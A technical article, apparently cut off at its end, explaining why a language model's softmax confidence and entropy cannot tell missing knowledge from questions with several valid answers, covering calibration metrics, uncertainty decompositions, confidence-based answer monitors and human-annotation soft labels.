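# Why softmax confidence misleads when many next tokens are correct

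## How a language model's confidence is read, and why it can be low

Softmax confidence is the probability that a language model assigns to a possible next token. Many developers use it as an easily computed sign of reliability. Their software passes the output on if the most probable token has a high probability, and treats it as a possible mistake otherwise. This practice comes from image classifiers and similar networks, which choose from a fixed list of categories, only one of which is right. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the largest class probability the standard baseline for tests of whether a network can flag unfamiliar inputs.

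A sentence can often continue in several correct ways, and the model then splits the probability among them. A low probability may mean that the model lacks a fact, or only that several continuations are correct.

### From raw scores to probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. To choose the next token, it turns the prompt and everything written so far into a long list of numbers called the hidden state. It then multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix to produce a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed sum.

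The softmax function converts them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ its probability. Suppose the prompt is "Vänern is the largest lake in" and the vocabulary has only four tokens.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
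| Sweden | 5 | 148.4 | 0.930 |
| Norway | 2 | 7.4 | 0.046 |
| Finland | 1 | 2.7 | 0.017 |
| Denmark | 0 | 1.0 | 0.006 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit in the table leaves the probabilities exactly the same. If all four logits are equal, each token gets 0.25, whether the shared value is high or low.

The model then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. The model appends the token to the text and computes a new distribution for the next one. An answer of twelve tokens therefore comes with twelve distributions, one for each step.

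### The scores that monitors take from the distribution

The simplest score is the peak probability, the largest number in the distribution, which is 0.93 in the example. Entropy uses the whole distribution. It is the sum of −p ln p over all tokens, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The example has an entropy of 0.31 nats. The entropy would be 0 if one token had all the probability, and ln 4, or 1.39, if the four tokens were equally likely. Two distributions can have the same peak and very different entropies. For example, the entropy is 0.69 nats for two tokens at 0.5 each, but 2.65 for one token at 0.5 and fifty others at 0.01.

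Measures of confidence in a whole answer usually start from the sequence probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a sequence probability of 0.36. This product tends to shrink as answers get longer. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a sequence probability of about 0.35. It scores slightly lower than the three-token answer, even though each of its tokens was at least as probable as any token in the shorter one.

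Length normalisation corrects for this by averaging −ln p over the tokens, which gives 0.34 for the short answer and 0.11 for the long one. In language modelling, perplexity normally means e raised to this average. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the name for the average itself. Both versions rank answers in the same order of certainty. A related score, mean token entropy, averages the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position, so it takes account of tokens that the model could have written but did not.

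All of these need token probabilities, which some commercial systems do not offer. When Goloburda and colleagues (2026) extended their tests to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 in *Why Don't You Know?*, they could use only methods that work from the generated text alone.

Liang and colleagues distinguish "uncertainty" from "confidence", which researchers often treat as two ends of one scale. They define uncertainty as the spread of the model's predictions, for which no correct value exists, and confidence as an estimate that a given answer is right, which someone can check. Peak probability measures spread, but monitors use it as if it estimated correctness.

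### Two kinds of uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the task, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and could be removed with more data or a better model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a fair coin as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, since no amount of training data would let a model predict its flips with better than 50% accuracy.

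In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland" after giving "Finland" a probability of 5%. Vänern is in Sweden. The sentence has one right ending, so the low probability is a good reason to suspect an error, and the uncertainty is mainly epistemic.

Now suppose that the model writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" and that "lakes" also had a probability of 5%. This low probability does not indicate doubt that the lakes are beautiful, because the other 95% may lie on "landscapes", "cities" or "people", which are all compatible with the lakes being beautiful. Here the uncertainty is mainly aleatoric. Shortening the first sentence shows the same contrast. Only one country correctly completes "Vänern is the largest lake in ...", whereas "Vänern is ..."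 could correctly continue with "a", "the", "located", "deep" and many other words.

Most real cases mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A standard formula separates them using several models, or several plausible settings of one model's parameters. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. The average entropy of their individual predictions counts as aleatoric. The remainder measures how much the models disagree and counts as epistemic. If one model gives 99% to the first of two answers and another gives 99% to the second, the averaged prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, of which 0.64 is disagreement. If both models give 50–50, the total is again 0.69 nats, but the disagreement is zero.

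This is hard to apply to large language models because, as Liang and colleagues note, the parameters are so numerous and so often inaccessible that nobody can readily obtain a distribution over them. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) estimates the epistemic part using only one model. It measures how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in the parameters, and assumes that uncertainty is equal in every direction of parameter space. The estimates predicted correct answers better on some benchmarks than on others.

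The definitions are also in dispute. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no problem down to two candidate models, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among plausible models, but close to its minimum if the term means how many models remain plausible. They also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty, across a wide range of methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so high that the estimates can hardly be measuring separate things.

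The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also hard to apply in practice to a system that talks to people. If a user asks when "that building" went up, one follow-up question can remove the uncertainty about which building they meant, even though it looks aleatoric, and hence irreducible, because no further training would remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the split does not suit interactive systems. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, call it too crude for language models but keep it as a conceptual starting point.

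### Four causes of a flat distribution

Goloburda and colleagues chose their three sources of uncertainty (missing knowledge, several valid answers and unclear questions) partly because each calls for a different action from the system. Differences in wording, which they treat as a complication, are a fourth cause of low confidence.

Variation in wording is the most harmless cause of low confidence. In an example from Liang and colleagues, "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer but begin with different tokens. A model that splits its probability evenly between them has a peak probability of 0.5 at the first step, even though there is no uncertainty about the amount. The right response is to accept the answer. Semantic entropy targets this case by grouping answers by meaning before measuring their spread.

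A clear question can also have several valid answers, which is called output variability. Goloburda and colleagues give the example of asking for an animal that lives in the desert, where a camel and a scorpion are both good answers. If N answers are equally probable, each gets 1/N, and a score based on −ln p rises to ln N. With twenty such animals, the highest probability falls to 0.05 and the score is 3.0 nats, although all twenty answers are correct. The system should again accept the output, provided that the probability lies on valid answers. A model that hasn't learned which animals live in the desert may also spread its probability, but over unsuitable ones.

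The third cause is input ambiguity, where the answer depends on how one reads an underspecified question. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives an example with two defensible answers: 256, the total number of levels, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. Unlike with the desert animals, a system cannot pick either answer at random. The user presumably had one reading in mind, so the system should ask which.

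Confidence can also be misleadingly high. Goloburda and colleagues found that models usually settle on one reading of an unclear question and answer it with apparent confidence, so the distribution may not be flat when it should be. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Agents tend to be overconfident, which weakens the signals that would prompt them to ask a clarifying question.

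Most monitors are built to catch low confidence caused by missing knowledge. For example, Xia and colleagues reproduce a test question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The answer is Michio Sugeno. A model that never learned this may spread its probability over many plausible engineers' names, and whichever one it writes is probably wrong. The system should check the answer against an outside source or withhold it.

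When the next-token distribution is flat, a system may need to accept the output, ask the user a question, or check or withhold the answer, depending on the cause. For example, a model could give equal logits to four country names after "Vänern is the largest lake in", or to four acceptable words after "Vänern is". Both distributions have a peak of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.39 nats, and one can prove that no calculation on one such distribution can recover the cause. Current descriptions often leave out this difference. Ou and colleagues, for instance, say that a flat distribution over tokens indicates diminished certainty about the next step. This is true of certainty about which token will come next, but not necessarily of certainty about whether the output is right.

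### How researchers grade a confidence score

A score can be good in more than one way, and the common measures reward different things.

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it states match observed frequencies. Of the answers it gives a 30% probability, about 30% should be correct. Ahdritz and colleagues report that language models come close to this on multiple-choice questions, at least before the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

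Developers first train a language model to predict text. A well-calibrated 5% on "lakes" means that the text would continue with that word about one time in twenty. The 5% is an accurate forecast of wording, but it doesn't measure how likely the landscape is to have lakes, so better calibration in this sense does not solve the problem.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures miscalibration by grouping predictions of similar confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, with larger groups given more weight. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 80% right, and another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 65% right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The result depends on how the predictions are grouped, a weakness that Gillis and Trappenberg note. A low ECE can also be uninformative.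 A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify its errors.

AUROC measures this ability to sort. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With an uncertainty score, the wrong answers should score higher. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence score would leave it unchanged but could ruin the calibration.

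The two measures can disagree. Ou and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.71, so it was somewhat useful for ranking answers, but its ECE was 0.74, so it was nearly useless as a probability of being right. On mathematical word problems that the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, perplexity's AUROC fell to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. Xia and colleagues found that perplexity was close to guessing on two multiple-choice benchmarks. The options there are fixed, so multiple valid answers can't explain the result. Some failures of basic confidence scores therefore have other causes.

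The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) asks how much a system gains by throwing out its most uncertain answers. Say that a model gives ten answers and three are wrong. Rejecting three at random leaves the expected accuracy at 70%. A perfect score would reject the three errors and leave 100%. A score that catches two of the errors and rejects one good answer leaves six right out of seven, or 86%, about half of the possible gain. PRR makes this comparison across a whole range of rejection rates, using the areas under the curves:

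PRR = (AUC of the score − AUC of random rejection) / (AUC of perfect rejection − AUC of random rejection)

A value of 1 matches perfect rejection and 0 matches random rejection. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) describes uncertainty estimates that score below 0 as harmful, because the system would do better to reject answers at random. Goloburda and colleagues stop the curve at 75% rejection because a system that refuses nearly everything has little practical use.

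### What a monitor does with the number

A confidence-based monitor uses such a score to determine what happens to the output. In the basic design that Xia and colleagues describe, the model writes an answer, and the monitor computes a score and compares it with a fixed threshold. The user sees the answer if its score is at or above the threshold, and "I do not know" otherwise. Liang and colleagues list other options for more elaborate systems, including revising an answer that the supplied documents may not support, asking the user to clarify, and reviewing the chain of reasoning.

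A monitor with a stricter threshold lets through fewer errors but also fewer answers overall. The errors that get through are the more obvious danger. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a wrong prediction made with 95% confidence gives false assurance and may go unquestioned.

False alarms, the correct outputs that a monitor stops, are easier to overlook. The harm they do depends on what the monitor does next. If it withholds the answer, the user loses a correct answer. If it prompts the user to clarify a question that was already clear, it wastes their effort. If it runs a check, that takes a search, another run of a model or some of a reviewer's time. This harm adds up quickly because most outputs of a good model are correct. For example, if 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a monitor flags 80% of the errors and 20% of the correct answers, it raises 260 alarms, of which 180 are false.

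Questions with many valid answers make this systematically worse, because the same kinds of harmless output trigger the alarm repeatedly. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a close parallel in active learning, where researchers choose which examples people should label next. Choosing by total entropy directs the labelling effort to inherently noisy inputs, from which the model has nothing more to learn. A reviewer who spends the day checking harmless answers about desert animals wastes effort in much the same way.

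Moving the threshold does not solve this. A monitor that stops every token below 10% catches "Finland" but also stops "lakes". Lowering the threshold to 4% lets both through.

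## Theory: what a single probability distribution can and cannot show

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Illusion of Certainty* that no calculation can, in general, tell ambiguity from ignorance, even if it uses the whole distribution instead of a threshold on one probability. They also proved why confidence scores do well on the usual benchmarks, whose questions have only one right answer.

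### Two parts of a model's loss

In the proofs, answering a question means choosing among K possible answers. Answers with the same meaning count as one, however they are worded. Answer i has a true probability tᵢ, and the model gives it probability pᵢ. If a question has a single right answer, that answer has a true probability of 1 and the others have 0.

Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts answers drawn from the true distribution. It is the average of −ln pᵢ over those draws, and it splits exactly into two parts:

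−Σ tᵢ ln pᵢ = −Σ tᵢ ln tᵢ + Σ tᵢ ln(tᵢ / pᵢ)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, which depends only on the question. Tomov and colleagues call it the aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model's. It is zero if the two distributions match, and it grows as the model gives too little probability to answers common in the true distribution. They call this mismatch the epistemic uncertainty, assuming that the model could in principle represent the true distribution, so better training could remove the mismatch.

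One of their test questions asks for one princess in the film *Frozen*. They searched Wikipedia and counted 188 passages that supported "Elsa" and 91 that supported "Anna", so they set the true probabilities at 0.67 and 0.33. The entropy of this distribution is 0.63 nats. A model that gives Elsa 0.9 and Anna 0.1 has a cross-entropy of 0.83 nats, so the KL divergence is 0.20 nats.

Kotelevskii and colleagues had derived a more general version in *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024). It holds for any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a loss that is lowest on average only when a forecaster states the true probabilities. It splits the expected loss into the Bayes risk, which even a perfect forecaster would incur, and the excess risk, which is the rest. With the logarithmic loss, these are the entropy and the KL divergence.

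A monitor has access to the model's distribution but not the true one. It can compute the entropy of the model's distribution, but this is neither of the two terms. The aleatoric term is the entropy of the true distribution, and the two entropies are equal only in special cases, such as when the two distributions are identical.

### Why confidence works when one answer is right

If only one answer is right, the true entropy is zero. Every term of the KL divergence also vanishes except the one for the right answer, which leaves:

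epistemic uncertainty = −ln(probability on the right answer)

A model that gives the right answer 0.8 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.22 nats. With a probability of 0.05, the figure is 3.00.

The monitor does not know which answer is right, but it does know that the right answer cannot have more than the peak probability. A low peak is therefore enough to show that epistemic uncertainty is high. The first theorem of Tomov and colleagues makes the same argument from entropy. If the entropy is at least δ, the peak can be no higher than some value α, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least −ln α. To find α, one gives a single answer the probability α, divides the rest equally among the other K − 1 answers, and solves for the α at which the entropy is exactly δ:

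−α ln α − (1 − α) ln((1 − α) / (K − 1)) = δ

With two possible answers and an entropy of at least 0.5 nats, the peak can be at most about 0.80, and epistemic uncertainty is at least about 0.22 nats. These bounds loosen as the number of possible answers grows, because many unlikely answers can add entropy without lowering the peak much. With ten answers and an entropy of 0.5 nats, the peak can be as high as 0.91, and epistemic uncertainty can be as low as 0.09 nats.

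Low entropy cannot give the same kind of guarantee, since a model can be confident and wrong. The second theorem therefore gives only a probability. Let γ be the lowest peak that is possible when entropy is at most δ, and let L be the model's average epistemic uncertainty over all questions. (With one right answer, this is also its average loss.) Among questions with an entropy of at most δ, the share whose epistemic uncertainty is at most −ln γ is at least:

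1 − L / (−ln(1 − γ) × share of questions with entropy of at most δ)

With δ at 0.5 nats, γ is again about 0.80. If the confident choice is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.20, so each such error has a loss of at least 1.61 nats. A model with an average loss of 0.2 nats can therefore make these errors on at most 12% of all questions. If 80% of the questions have low entropy, the errors make up at most 16% of those, and the other 84% or more have an epistemic uncertainty of at most 0.22 nats.

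For a model with an average loss of 1.3 nats, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Low entropy is therefore reassuring only if the model does well on average on similar questions.

Together, the two theorems imply that entropy rises and falls with epistemic uncertainty when only one answer is right and the model is reasonably good. This explains why entropy has seemed to measure epistemic uncertainty on so many benchmarks.

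### Why confidence fails when several answers may be right

The result changes once the true distribution can take any form. Another test question asks for one essential component of the fire triangle, the three things a fire needs. Tomov and colleagues put the true probabilities at 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. If a model gives exactly these probabilities, its entropy is 1.09 nats, almost the maximum for three answers, but its KL divergence from the true distribution is zero, the best possible value.

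Now suppose someone asks the same model which of the three a carbon dioxide extinguisher mainly displaces, and it again gives 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. Only oxygen is right, so the epistemic uncertainty is −ln 0.29, or 1.24 nats. The peak and the entropy haven't changed. Any formula that uses only these three probabilities must give the same result for both questions, although the model has no epistemic uncertainty about the first and a lot about the second.

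The general proof is just as short. Take any distribution over K answers that a model could produce.

- If the true distribution is identical to it, the KL divergence is zero.
- If only the model's least probable answer is right, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that answer's probability. The smallest of K probabilities cannot exceed 1/K, so the divergence is at least ln K.

Every possible output is therefore perfect under one truth and badly wrong under another. The argument also applies to a next-token distribution, where K is the vocabulary size.

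With one right answer, a flat distribution could not be perfect, and this is what gave the first theorem its minimum. Without that restriction the minimum disappears. Low entropy loses its meaning too, since a good model may need to spread its probability to match the truth. A confident model and an undecided one can even swap places:

| Probabilities for heat, fuel and oxygen | Entropy (nats) | KL if only heat is right | KL if all three are equally right |
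|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |

Tomov and colleagues note that ambiguity alone does not cause the problem. If a monitor's designer knew that all K answers were equally right, they could calculate the KL divergence exactly, and high entropy would be a good sign. But the designer usually does not know how much ambiguity to expect.

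### Why disagreement between models does not help

A common remedy is the standard formula that treats disagreement among several models as the epistemic part of the uncertainty. This disagreement is part of the averaged prediction's entropy, so it cannot exceed that entropy. When only one answer is right, large disagreement therefore means that the average is flat, which by the first theorem implies high epistemic uncertainty.

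This link also fails to hold when several answers can be right. Suppose three models answer the fire-triangle question with complete certainty, one with heat, one with fuel and one with oxygen. Their disagreement is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, the maximum for three models. If the three answers are equally common in the true distribution, the averaged prediction matches it exactly, with a KL divergence of zero.

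Agreement between models can also mislead. If all three models spread their probability evenly and only oxygen is right, their disagreement is zero, but the KL divergence is 1.10 nats.

Disagreement between models can also miss ignorance that they share. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, built a set of problems in which a hidden coin flip decides which of two labels has a 90% probability and which has 10%. The examples the networks receive carry no information about the flip, so their best prediction is 50–50. Knowing the flip would improve that prediction by 0.368 nats, and the true epistemic uncertainty stays at this value however long the networks train.

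Young trained groups of eight small networks on these problems. Disagreement within a group fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because successful training led all eight networks to the same hedged prediction. Language models that had all learned to hedge in the same way would disagree just as little.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) explain in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* that disagreement measures conflict among the hypotheses the models already represent, so it cannot reveal that they all lack the right one. They tested five image classifiers trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, using a mixture of familiar images and photographs of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but the models did not systematically disagree more about them than about familiar images. Disagreement among five equally weighted models also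 cannot exceed ln 5, or about 1.61 nats, no matter how unfamiliar the input is.

### How far the proof reaches

The impossibility result covers every score that a monitor computes only from the model's distribution over answers. These scores include peak probability, entropy, the gap between the top two answers, and semantic entropy. Recalibrating a score does not help, because the recalibrated score is still a function of the same distribution. Sampling a thousand answers does not help either, because it only estimates that distribution more precisely.

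However, the proof does not rule out using other information that a monitor may have, most obviously the text of the question. "What is one essential component" implies that several answers are correct, while "which component does the extinguisher mainly displace" implies that only one is. The model computes its distribution from this text, so the text can contain clues that are missing from the distribution.

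The hidden state may also contain such clues, and so may the raw logits, because softmax discards their overall level. Tomov and colleagues tested hidden states in experiments, but their theorems do not cover them. A monitor could also compare the distributions a model produces for several versions of a prompt, which also uses more than a single distribution.

More data can help only if it is the right kind. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that predicts from X-rays a 50% chance that a bone will need a cast. Every scan with this prediction may be truly ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to distinguish between them.

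In both situations half of the patients end up with a cast, so the model is perfectly calibrated. If each scan appears only once, with one label, even unlimited labelled scans cannot show which situation holds. A second doctor's independent opinion on each scan can reveal the difference, which is the idea behind training on paired answers.

This is also a worst-case result. It shows that any given output is compatible with two very different truths, but not how often each occurs. If a trivia service collects 200 outputs with flat distributions, and 180 come from single-answer questions that the model cannot answer, treating a flat distribution as ignorance is right 90% of the time. In a brainstorming tool, 180 of the 200 might come from open questions that the model handles well, and the same rule would be right only 10% of the time.

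Low confidence can therefore still correlate with ignorance on real questions. In experiments by Tomov and colleagues, scores stayed somewhat above chance on the less ambiguous of two datasets. But the correlation depends on the mix of questions as well as on the score, so a designer who measures it on trivia has no reason to expect it in a brainstorming tool.

### Matching the true distribution and avoiding invalid answers

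So far, "epistemic uncertainty" has meant the distance between the model's distribution and the true one. Most monitors have a different purpose, which is to catch wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, divide all plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, and define a model's error rate as the total probability it gives to errors. The remainder is the probability on valid answers:

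V = Σ pᵢ, summed over all valid answers

The total probability that the model assigns to the valid answers is the chance that an answer sampled from it is acceptable. This chance does not depend on how the model divides the probability among those answers.

The two targets can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose there are three possible answers and the true distribution is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so only the first two are valid.

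| Model's probabilities | KL divergence (nats) | Probability on valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.7 |

The model that always gives the first answer never makes an error, but its KL divergence is infinite because it gives no probability to an answer that is right half of the time. The other model is much closer to the true distribution, yet 30% of its sampled answers are wrong. (With greedy decoding it would always choose the first answer and never be wrong, so the error rate also depends on how the system picks an answer.)

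A little algebra shows how the targets are related. If all of the true probability lies on valid answers, then:

KL divergence = −ln V + KL divergence among the valid answers alone

The last term uses the model's probabilities for the valid answers, rescaled to add up to 1. The term −ln V penalizes probability on invalid answers, and the last term penalizes dividing the rest in the wrong proportions. For the model with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the two terms are 0.36 and 0.01 nats, so nearly all of its divergence comes from the invalid answer. For the model that always gives the first answer, they are zero and infinity.

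A small KL divergence thus guarantees a high total probability on valid answers, V. If the divergence is 0.1 nats, V is at least 0.90. A large divergence does not imply a low V, since it may come entirely from wrong proportions among the valid answers. When a question has only one valid answer, there are no proportions to get wrong, and the KL divergence is −ln V. If a benchmark contains only such questions, we cannot tell from it which of the two targets a score measures.

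A model can avoid errors without matching the distribution of language. Kalai and colleagues give the examples of a model that always responds "I don't know" and one that only repeats random passages from an error-free training set. They also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or miss part of the range of valid ones.

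Proportions matter if a model is supposed to imitate the spread of answers in a survey, but much less if a person wants the name of one princess and is happy with "Elsa" every time. Tomov and colleagues base their true probabilities on how often Wikipedia supports each answer. This is a reasonable estimate of what a model would learn from its training text, but heat isn't a better answer than oxygen just because more passages mention it.

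To keep the KL divergence finite, they gave a probability of 0.01 to any true answer missing from the model's samples. A model that always said "Elsa" would then have a divergence of about 0.9 nats, even though it was never wrong. A monitor that predicted this divergence perfectly would raise false alarms about such a model.

Goloburda and colleagues instead count any valid answer as correct. They cite Yang and colleagues, who observed that peak probability falls as the number of valid answers rises, while the total probability on valid answers stays stable. We would expect this pattern if models have often learned the answers and divide their probability among more of them.

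The impossibility result still applies when the target is the total probability on valid answers. With probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29, this total is 1 if all three answers are valid and 0.29 if only oxygen is. A monitor cannot calculate the total without knowing which answers are valid, and the model's distribution does not contain that information.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith and colleagues offer a way to choose among targets. They start with the decision someone has to make and the loss from each mistake, then define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available choice. This gives the variance when the task is to predict a number and the loss is squared error, and the entropy when the task is to state probabilities and the loss is logarithmic.

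Peak probability is the right score for predicting which answer will be drawn from a distribution. If every wrong guess has a loss of 1 and a correct guess has a loss of 0, the best guess is the most probable answer, and its expected loss is 1 minus the peak probability. A monitor meant to accept any true continuation has a different loss, and the two losses are the same only if exactly one continuation is acceptable.

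### What the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean

The choice of target is easy to overlook because researchers define "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty in different ways. Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought. Epistemic uncertainty can mean disagreement among models, the number of plausible models, how far an input lies from the training data, or whatever remains after subtracting an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Under the last definition, any change in what "aleatoric" means also changes what "epistemic" means.

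The meaning of "aleatoric" is also unsettled. If someone fits a straight line to curved data, some error will remain even with unlimited data. Some researchers count this error as aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while others do not because a curve could. Tomov and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the model can represent the true distribution.

Young proved that the most common definition of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the most common way of measuring it. The definition is the part of the uncertainty that more training data would remove, and the measure is disagreement among the plausible explanations of the data. Young's simplest example has 0.69 nats of uncertainty, all of it epistemic by that measure. This uncertainty stays the same however much data is collected from the same source, but a single observation from a different source removes it completely.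 Users who see only one number for epistemic uncertainty therefore cannot tell from it whether to collect more data or different data.

These disputes matter to the designer of a monitor because the labels often determine what the monitor does. Suppose several models all answer "Elsa" every time. Their epistemic uncertainty is high in the sense used by Tomov and colleagues, because "Anna" is missing. It is zero when measured by disagreement between the models, and probably low when measured by distance from the training data, because there is plenty of text about *Frozen*. A monitor that searches the web whenever "epistemic uncertainty" is high would check this harmless answer either every time or never, depending on which definition its supplier used.

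The word "aleatoric" can also lead a designer to make the opposite mistake and accept outputs with high aleatoric uncertainty, reasoning that several answers are possible and the uncertainty can't be reduced. That works for a question about desert animals, but if the user has not said which building they mean, the monitor would let through a guess when the system should have asked the user. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) addresses this by splitting the Bayes risk further, with a separate term, specification uncertainty, for uncertainty about what the user intended.

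*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post by Kirchhof and the same co-authors, describes an older view from engineering. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argued that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" only record which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. On this view, a chatbot's uncertainty about what the user means would be epistemic while it can ask another question, and would become aleatoric when it decides to stop asking.

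The blog post advises researchers to define the two words each time they use them and to start from the task. It cites tests by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the best score for detecting wrong outputs was not the best one for deciding when to abstain. For a monitor, starting from the task means first deciding which outputs count as acceptable, and how bad it would be to withhold a good one or let a bad one through.

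## Human annotation studies: from disagreement over labels to choices of the next word

A monitor has no access to the true distribution over answers, but researchers can estimate it by asking many people the same question. They first did this for tasks with a fixed list of categories, and later for the next word in a text. Their data show how much a question's ambiguity should lower a model's confidence, and how closely the confidence of real models follows that ambiguity.

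### Soft labels and the majority vote

Most datasets for classifiers store one label per item. When annotators disagree, the dataset's creators usually keep the majority label and discard the other votes. A soft label records the share of votes each label received. If 60 of 100 annotators call a request polite and 40 call it neutral, the soft label is (0.6, 0.4). *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that discarding the minority votes makes models overconfident about ambiguous items.

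ChaosNLI, which Nie and colleagues published in 2020, is a large collection of such votes on English sentences. In its task, natural language inference, annotators read a premise and a hypothesis and decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. Nie and colleagues chose items on which no label had won more than three of five earlier votes, then collected 100 new votes on each. Five votes give only a rough estimate of the true shares. If 80% of people favour one label, five annotators will all choose it about a third of the time, and the item will look unambiguous.

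Scoring a model against the majority label can make it look miscalibrated when annotators disagree. Suppose people split 60/40 on each of 100 items, and a model always gives the more popular label a probability of 0.6. Its top choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100% while its confidence is 60%. The ECE is therefore 0.40, and the model looks badly underconfident. If a researcher instead compares each prediction with the label of one randomly chosen annotator, the model is right 60% of the time on average, so it is perfectly calibrated.

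Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, demonstrated the flaw on about 1,500 ChaosNLI items. They built an "oracle" that outputs the exact shares of the human votes, and compared it with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model they had trained for this task. The oracle's ECE was 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14. Since the oracle's top choice is always the majority label, its ECE is 1 minus the average probability it gives that label. The most popular label must therefore have won about 75% of the votes on average. To reach an ECE of zero, the oracle would have to assign probability 1 to the majority label even on items where people disagree.

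Majority-based calibration can also make an uninformative model look good. Suppose annotators agree on every one of another 100 items, and label A is right for 60 of them and label B for 40. A model that cannot distinguish the two groups gives A a probability of 0.6 every time. It is right on 60% of the items with a confidence of 60%, so its ECE is zero.

| Measure, for a model that always gives A 0.6 | People split 60/40 on every item | People all choose A on 60 items and B on 40 |
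|---|---|---|
| ECE against the majority label | 0.40 | 0 |
| ECE against a random annotator | 0 | 0 |
| Average distance from the human votes | 0 | 0.48 |

The model in the middle column has learned everything about how people label these items, while the one in the right-hand column has learned only which label is more common. Scoring against a random annotator removes the unfair penalty, but, as with the calibrated X-ray model, it cannot distinguish the two cases, which only an item-by-item comparison can do.

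The distance in the last row is the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. It is one of three item-level measures that Baan and colleagues proposed:

- The entropy error is the model's entropy minus the entropy of the human votes.
- The ranking score is the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as people do.
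- The distribution error is the TVD between the model's probabilities and the human shares.

If people split their votes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) over three labels, a model that predicts (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) has exactly the right entropy but ranks the last two labels in the wrong order. A model that predicts (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) ranks the labels correctly, but its entropy is 0.61 nats instead of 0.90. Both predictions have a total variation distance (TVD) of 0.2 from the human votes.

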